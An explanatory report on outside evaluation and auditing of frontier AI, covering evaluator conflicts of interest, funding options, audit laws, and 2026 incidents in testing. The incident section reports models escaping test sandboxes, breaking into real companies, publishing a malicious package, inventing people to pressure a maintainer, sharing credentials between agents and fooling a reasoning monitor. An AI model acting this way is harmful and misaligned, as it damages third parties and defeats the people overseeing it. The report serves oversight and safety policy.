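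On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Under these conditions, a developer could still choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, which is enough to cause what the first row of the table describes.

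Smaller evaluators such as SecureBio combine developers' fees with grants, and grants can bias findings too. A donor who is very worried about AI might prefer alarming results, which would bias the evaluator in the opposite direction from a developer's fee.

Individual auditors can have a financial stake even when their employer doesn't. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, often because they used to work there. Someone with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a bad finding lowered the company's value by 5%. These experts can't always sell their shares first, because many of the companies aren't publicly traded. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

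### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to the developer's next model, logs and staff, all of which the developer can withdraw. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access.

Access to models matters much more to METR than free computing credits. The credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, or roughly 0.6% of the $71 million that donors had recently pledged, so METR could presumably have paid for them. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer won't provide it.

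METR, unusually, disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had influenced the design of the exercise. Any participant could withdraw without METR telling the public, until that participant approved the use of its private information. Four companies completed the exercise, and readers can't know whether a fifth began it and left. If companies with worse practices were more likely to leave, the report would be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true.

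The need for good relationships also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is reasonable if METR held flattering claims to the same standard. Otherwise, the report would favour the companies, and readers couldn't tell from the published text.

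METR did keep one important protection, since the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR made only minor changes in response and stands by its conclusions.

METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe this way. METR replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the possible answers were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the argument also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed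 up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote a second version of the review after learning what Anthropic planned to change, then published both and recommended the original. Readers could see how Anthropic's response had altered the assessment. Other evaluators could easily do the same to guard against reviews being softened without readers knowing.

METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of the criticism, since Anthropic later shared internal data for the November report and admitted the six-person team. This suggests that developers don't always punish frankness. The criticism was a fairly mild test, though, because METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a model would test the relationship much more.

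Refusing payment is also expensive because, as Barnes explained, METR has to compete with developers to hire people who can follow the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments. An evaluator with less generous donors might have to take developers' money or do without those people.

### Pooled funds

The most developed alternative is a common fund. In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a fund. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Four companies paying the higher amount would provide $200 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

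If developers paid into a shared fund instead of hiring evaluators themselves, a developer could no longer reward an evaluator for a favourable report by hiring it again. The main objection is that developers would still collectively provide all the money. An evaluator could criticise one company fairly safely, but it might anger every contributor if it concluded that the whole industry was moving too fast. If contributions were voluntary, the developers could all reduce theirs. A compulsory levy would address much of this objection, and Brundage and colleagues include levies among their options.

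A single fund would also become the only large customer in the market, so an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers might struggle to find other work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a related concern about embedded evaluators when he warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Having two or three funds would reduce the danger but duplicate some administration.

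### Assigned evaluators

A pooled fund helps less if developers can still choose who tests them. In Gujarat, the researchers changed both how auditors were paid and who chose them. Evaluators who are assigned to clients have less reason to please them, because a favorable report no longer improves the chance of getting the next job.

A lottery might assign a group that specialises in deception to test a model for biological risks, and some subjects have very few qualified groups. The fund could instead use accreditation to identify the groups qualified for each subject and choose among them at random. If only one group qualifies, the fund could assign it openly.

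Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a fixed period, as auditors of listed British companies do. But a new evaluator would know less about the company. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to clear up their mistake about an agent's name, and a newcomer every year would probably make more such mistakes. If terms overlapped, the old evaluator could pass on some of this knowledge to the new one, but this would require two teams for a while.

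Assignment without compulsory access has an obvious weakness, because a developer that dislikes the result of the draw can decline to cooperate.

### Public money

Governments can pay evaluators with tax money or run the tests themselves. Either way, the funding does not depend on a developer's goodwill, and government testers can also use classified information. But a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may prefer reassuring findings, and a new administration can cut the budget or replace the people in charge.

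Multi-year grants from more than one government would make evaluators less vulnerable to a change in any one government's priorities. But a publicly funded evaluator without legal powers still has to ask the developer for access.

### Insurers as customers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate evaluation more than a favorable one. One precedent is the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

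Boilers are much easier to insure than frontier AI because boiler accidents are local and an insurer with many customers can learn how often they happen. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the worst risks from AI are global and affect many people at once. An insurer also cares only about what it might have to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $100 million. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000, too little to justify even the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

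Insurance suits smaller and more frequent harms, such as a deployer's chatbot giving bad advice or leaking customer records. Clearer liability laws and higher policy limits could extend coverage somewhat, but an insurer still can't pay for a loss bigger than its own assets.

Large customers such as banks could also pay evaluators, since they want to know whether a model is safe to use. But each bank would prefer to wait for another to pay for the test, and each mostly cares about damage to itself.

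### Cooling-off periods and revenue limits

Cooling-off periods address the personal incentives of staff more than the effect of fees. If an evaluator's researcher hopes for a job at the developer that pays $250,000 a year more than her current one, she has a personal reason to please the developer, whoever pays her employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

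A long waiting period between developer and evaluator jobs could worsen a severe staff shortage. People might avoid becoming evaluators if it closed off the best-paid jobs in their field, and former developer employees' knowledge would be out of date before they could use it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical part of an audit while someone without such ties leads it and signs the findings. They admit that the subcontractor could in practice run the audit while the lead auditor leads in name only, but a signature at least makes someone accountable.

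Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An evaluator whose four customers pay equally gets 25% of its income from each. It would need at least seven customers to stay within 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%, which is more than the number of leading frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on clients outside frontier AI. Enron shows a weakness in any such limit, since a client that is minor for the firm can be vital to the partner in charge.

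### Disclosure

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start with, and AEF-1 already calls for it. A reader who knows that an evaluator shares an office with developers' staff can treat the evaluator's judgement calls with some caution and look more closely at its raw results.

The objection to disclosure is that it leaves the conflict in place, and readers have no good way to decide how much to discount a finding. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid evaluators at a disadvantage. Critics of METR can quote its own account of its offices, friendships and omitted claims, while the press releases about Accenture gave them much less to use. A standard form that every evaluator had to complete would remove some of that disadvantage. It would need to cover access and other business as well as fees, because METR would have very little to declare on a form limited to payment.

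## Accidents and responsibility when testing is contracted out

Contracting out a test affects who is responsible for the damage if it goes wrong. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems several times during tests. OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but outside testers ran most of the others.

### Why a test can do damage

In many cybersecurity tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model attacks a simulated network. Testers often switch off the classifiers that would block hacking in the released version, and they give the model software tools, hours to work and an instruction to attack. If the test environment is not fully isolated, the model can use the same tools to attack somebody's real computers.

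Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these exercises reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Repetition makes rare accidents likely. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security testing company Irregular, puts the accident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the company usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a release. If every run carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of at least one.

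### What the models reached

The Hugging Face breach began in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and took solutions to the benchmark from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider damage to those services, but Hugging Face's staff had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened.

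OpenAI announced this on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. All three took place in or around an Irregular test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later assessed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

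Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, the package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them, which probably limited the harm. Finally, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

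The search had missed a fourth incident. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems, again in a test that Irregular built. Anthropic found this in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Models from two other developers also reached the internet from Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access.

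Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

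After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Within another week, AISI, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed more. But three developers used the same faulty supplier, so their cases are weaker evidence of a general pattern than three unrelated failures would be.

### Internal and contracted tests

Irregular's mistake was the more elementary one. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). OpenAI had taken that precaution, and its models got out anyway. A developer that stopped using contractors would avoid errors like Irregular's but would still face the harder problem of containing models that can get past such measures,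 which OpenAI's own staff failed to do.

Anthropic's internal tests look somewhat better on this record, since its search of 481 million transcripts covered many of them. Its monitors found misconfigurations that models had used in internal tests, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic ran these searches itself, and its first one missed an incident.

The published rates don't show whether internal or contracted tests are safer. Irregular's figure is below 1 in 10,000, while AISI's is 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. This gap doesn't measure carelessness, because AISI was running a hard task with open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's rate also varied by model, with Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The Hugging Face breach could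 count as one failed test or as about 700 misbehaving agents. Nobody has published a total for all internal or all contracted tests, so nobody can calculate comparable rates.

### Who set up the tests and who noticed

| Test | Who set it up | Who noticed | Who told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI's security team | OpenAI contacted the other services; Hugging Face already knew |
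| Claude in Irregular's tests | Irregular built the tests, and Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Irregular | Irregular alerted OpenAI, two days after hearing from Anthropic | Neither company specified who did |
| AISI's July runs | AISI | AISI's security team, within about three days | AISI |

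The long delay in Anthropic's case came from weak monitoring on both sides. Anthropic generally had software check only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. If it had sampled 1 in 100 at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs it found in July. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

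Irregular argues that logs from a hacking test are hard to monitor because they are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring "is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

Irregular's deadlines probably made review harder. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The longest runs could take up about half or more of the available time. A reviewer who waits for such a run to finish has little time left to read it and is too late to stop an attack.

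AISI detected its problem much sooner, but partly by luck. Its general security monitoring picked up traffic leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of the alert. AISI told OpenAI about its model's involvement six days later.

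### How the companies divided the blame

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and accepted that either company could have checked it or read the logs more carefully. It promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is generous but leaves unclear who made the mistake. Meta's spokesperson more bluntly blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

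Irregular attributed the choice of a real company's name to "human oversight" and argued that the disclosures all concerned one issue from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of the three July incidents. One badly named target could explain the attacks on the company that shared its name, but not the malicious package on PyPI. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also complained that outsiders couldn't check any of Irregular's account.

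Irregular wrote that the case of the shared name revealed nothing particularly notable about any model, since the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. After further experiments, however, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. It judged that Opus 4.7 had been reckless to attack a company it recognised as real.

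Mythos 5 worried Anthropic more. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this in only about 1% of cases. Stronger evidence led the model to admit more often that the target might be real, but had no clear effect on what it did. The model gave up its original plan only when the researchers told it outright that it was on the public internet.

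Irregular therefore bears much of the blame for leaving the connection open and choosing a real company's name. But Anthropic supplied a prompt that wrongly told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic also trained the models. Better-behaved models would have stopped sooner, and no contractor could have trained them to do so.

### Contracts and the law

The public accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not describe what their contracts provide if an accident happens. A developer and a tester can agree on who pays, but the hacked company did not sign that agreement and could still bring a claim against either of them. The company would have to show who was at fault, but most of the evidence is in private logs.

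Criminal liability is harder to predict. Computer misuse offences generally require intent to get into a system without permission, and the people running Irregular's tests apparently thought the targets were simulated. The Record raised possible questions under data protection law as well. It reported that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had informed regulators, and that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation.

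### One supplier for several developers

Suppose three developers each use a different tester, and each tester has an independent 10% chance of making a serious error in a given year. The chance that all three developers are affected in the same year is 0.1%. If they share one tester, and its errors affect every customer, the chance is 10%. The expected number of affected developers is 0.3 in both cases, so sharing a tester doesn't in itself cause more accidents, but it does make them happen together.

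A joint failure can also interrupt several companies' testing at once. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. Any customer that relied on Irregular for realistic tests with internet access therefore lost them at the same time as its competitors.

One advantage of sharing a tester is that a warning can travel quickly. Irregular alerted OpenAI the day before Anthropic went public about the problem. But outsiders can't tell how far the problem went, because Irregular declined to tell The Record whether it had affected any other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer, but that is not evidence that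 a Google model broke into anything.

Testing competitors' models side by side can let them help each other. During AISI's runs, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol then used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

### Secrets and in-house skill

A tester with several customers may have access to several unreleased models, some without their usual safeguards, so a thief who broke into one small company could get access to all of them. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Secure enclaves and work on the developer's premises can reduce this risk, but most testing doesn't use them yet.

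Secrecy also makes accidents harder to investigate. A transcript of a failed test may contain the developer's confidential information, the tester's private tasks and the victim's passwords. Irregular now wants companies to agree in advance how they will share such records. Anthropic published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package, but in July it was withholding the others to protect the organisations affected.

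Loss of skill would be slower and harder to see. A developer that leaves a kind of testing to outside specialists may eventually employ nobody who can judge whether the work is done well. There is little direct evidence that this has happened at a frontier developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both still run their own cyber tests.

In the July review, Anthropic's staff stopped all cyber evaluations on the day they began looking and had identified three incidents by the next day. Without people who could read the transcripts, Anthropic would have had to wait for Irregular to find its own mistake. But skilled staff are of little use if nobody asks them to check the supplier. That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

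A bank or hospital that hires a contractor would likewise need at least one person who could read the logs and rerun a sample of the tests.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic restarted its internal cyber tests first. On 31 August it announced that external tests of unreleased models had also resumed, after a pause of "several weeks", as Reuters reported. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

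- Run the model without internet access by default, and check the setup before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the test environment beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction that holds even if someone has left a connection open.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

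Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring software.

When Anthropic tried the new monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. An outside tester therefore can't count on a newer model to make up for a badly sealed environment.

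Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual reviews and promised a white paper on safe testing. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and incident reporting. METR signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with permission to speak to staff about confidential matters.

These measures make tests safer partly by making them less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic will still consider allowing access for some tests of unreleased models, if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. AISI will no longer allow access by default, and its staff will have to justify it each time.

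## Laws that require outside audits and the supply of auditors

Anthropic, Irregular and AISI adopted their new precautions voluntarily, so they can drop them. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside checks, but Illinois is the only American state with a law that makes frontier developers hire an outside auditor, and that duty doesn't begin until 2028.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

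The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main section. That section requires a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

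The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, so auditors will have little to examine at first, and the public may not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

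The auditor doesn't have to test any models. If a developer's framework sets a very high threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the developer could pass the audit with a model that is very good at hacking, provided the threshold was applied as written. The framework also has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but the Act sets no minimum for their use.

A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. A voluntary promise of outside testing therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, which gives developers a reason to word it loosely. Some already do. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's policy uses the same phrase.

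Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved in fees. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The Act also has no provision for stopping a release because of a bad audit.

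### New York and California

New York came close to being the first to require audits. The original RAISE Act would have made large developers hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit, but legislators dropped the requirement when they amended the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Large developers will have to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that none were involved.

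California already had the same disclosure rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits, but the state's frontier AI law left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, both about auditors.

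The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced the first of them, SB 813, as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", along with procedures for suspending them. Nobody has to hire one, but there is an indirect incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

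AB 1405 sets stricter rules, but only for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also can't audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

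California will regulate who may sell audits but will not require any developer to buy one. Illinois does require developers to buy an audit. The developer chooses the auditor, which needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence.

### The European code and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, most strictly those that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Older models have until August 2027 to comply.

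In Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

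The first exception saves evaluators from retesting minor updates, though it relies on the kind of comparison between models that went wrong for Anthropic in 2026. The second weakens the rule most when evaluators are scarce. A developer that starts looking for a tester too late shouldn't qualify for it, but the Commission would have to judge what counts as early enough.

Signatories also promise to give enough outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available. Signatories can't train on the evaluators' questions without consent.

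The Commission can also order an evaluation itself and appoint independent experts to carry it out. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes how a draft from March 2026 would define these powers. The Commission could demand the model's weights and any access that the developer's employees have, and order the developer to switch off logging that might reveal what the evaluators are doing. That would be much more than SecureBio or METR can insist on. But these evaluations would happen when the Commission chose, rather than before every release.

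### Does any law require outside evaluation?

NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluations, while Charnock and colleagues, writing in September, listed both Illinois and the European code among regulatory requirements. NPR is right about evaluations, because none of these laws requires an outsider to test every frontier model before release. But Illinois had already passed a law requiring audits, as distinct from evaluations, and that requirement will be binding when it takes effect.

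| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires of them | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | 1 January 2027 | Binding, but no audit |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Set criteria for designating verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 | Binding on the agency, optional for developers |
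| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register before selling covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Binding on auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Have outsiders test models, with two exceptions | In use since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Optional to sign |
| White House accord | Six companies | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | Voluntary |

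A federal law could change this. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule requires audits that are at least about as strict. NPR took the accord as a sign that the White House planned no regulation for now.

### How much work the rules would create

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of "a few dozens of organizations globally". Fathom has campaigned for laws like SB 813, so it has an interest in the market's growth, but others also describe the field as small.

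Whether a few dozen is enough depends mostly on whether the rules call for one audit of each company or tests of each model. The following estimate of demand assumes that:

- The rules cover eight developers.
- A company audit takes six people 26 weeks.
- Each developer makes six major releases a year, and outsiders test each one in four risk areas.
- Each of those tests takes five people four weeks, which is the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary.
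- One person works 48 weeks a year.

The supply estimate assumes that "a few dozen" means 36 organisations and that a third of them can test frontier models. If those 12 each have 15 suitable staff who spend half their time on this work, they supply 90 person-years a year.

| Illustrative case | Company audits | Tests of releases | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois-style audits only | 26 | 0 | 26 |
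| Audits, and tests of all six releases | 26 | 80 | 106 |
| The same, with half the releases exempt | 26 | 40 | 66 |
| Audits, and tests of eleven releases | 26 | 147 | 173 |

On these numbers, Illinois alone would use less than a third of the supply. Requiring outside tests of every release would take more than the whole supply, and at Anthropic's 2026 pace of about eleven releases a year, the field would need to be nearly twice as big. The weakest assumption is the number of suitable staff. If each organisation has 8 instead of 15, the supply falls to 48 person-years, which would be too small even if half the releases were exempt.

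The totals also don't show shortages of particular skills, and a surplus of cybersecurity testers wouldn't make up for a shortage of biology testers. If biology is one of the four risk areas, six releases from each of eight developers means 48 biology tests a year. At four weeks each, those tests would keep four five-person teams busy all year, even if developers spaced their releases evenly.

Auditors also need computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face breach using free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor legally required to check a developer would be in an awkward position if it needed that developer's model to read the logs.

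Deployers could quickly take up whatever capacity is left. If 1,000 banks, hospitals and other companies each wanted a yearly audit that took two people two weeks, the audits would require about 83 person-years of work, nearly the entire estimated supply.

### What happened in New York City

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

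The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether a tool counts. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, which is what the study's title refers to.

Nearly all the audits that employers published showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum in discrimination cases. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so a tool that picks 40% of men and 32% of women has a ratio of 0.8 for women. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a worse result had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

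In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any, perhaps because rejected applicants didn't know that software was involved.

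Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its law uses computing power and revenue to determine who needs an audit, and these are harder to dispute than whether a tool is covered. Starting in 2027, large developers must also file disclosure statements, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can check whether a listed company has published an audit. A company close to the computing threshold could still leave itself off the list, because outsiders can't easily measure how much computing a training run used. The attorney general's office will also have to read the reports and decide which deviations justify a lawsuit.

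### More auditors without worse audits

Laws that require companies to buy audits create a market for cheap ones, especially when good auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. A small group of virologists could then qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it can audit a company's governance. Newcomers from other fields would know what they had to learn, and developers would spend less time vetting them. However, low standards would lend weak auditors credibility, while standards that are high or expensive to meet may cause small nonprofits to drop out.

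Accounting firms are the most obvious source of extra auditors. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, presumably because they already answer to a professional board. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is much of what Illinois requires. They have less experience getting a model to show what it can do, so they would relieve the shortage of company auditors more than the shortage of model testers.

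Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that America set up after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would write standards for the government to approve, and it could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. With only about eight company audits a year, it could review every one instead of a sample. If four people spent three weeks on each audit, the reviews would take two person-years. The reviewers would come from the same small pool as the auditors, but this seems a good use of them, since rechecks also discourage auditors from softening their findings.

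California has the beginnings of a body to oversee AI auditors. The agency that designates verification organisations will be able to suspend them for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept existing audit reports where practicable, if they meet its requirements, which would save scarce auditors from repeating work.

Legal protection could encourage more researchers to test AI products. A researcher who tests a public product without permission may breach its terms of service, and the developer can close her account or threaten to sue. Signatories of the European code promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Brundage and colleagues would extend "safe harbors" to auditors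 who follow best practices, but they warn against leaving a gap in liability. After an accident like those at Irregular, the hacked company should still be able to claim damages from someone.

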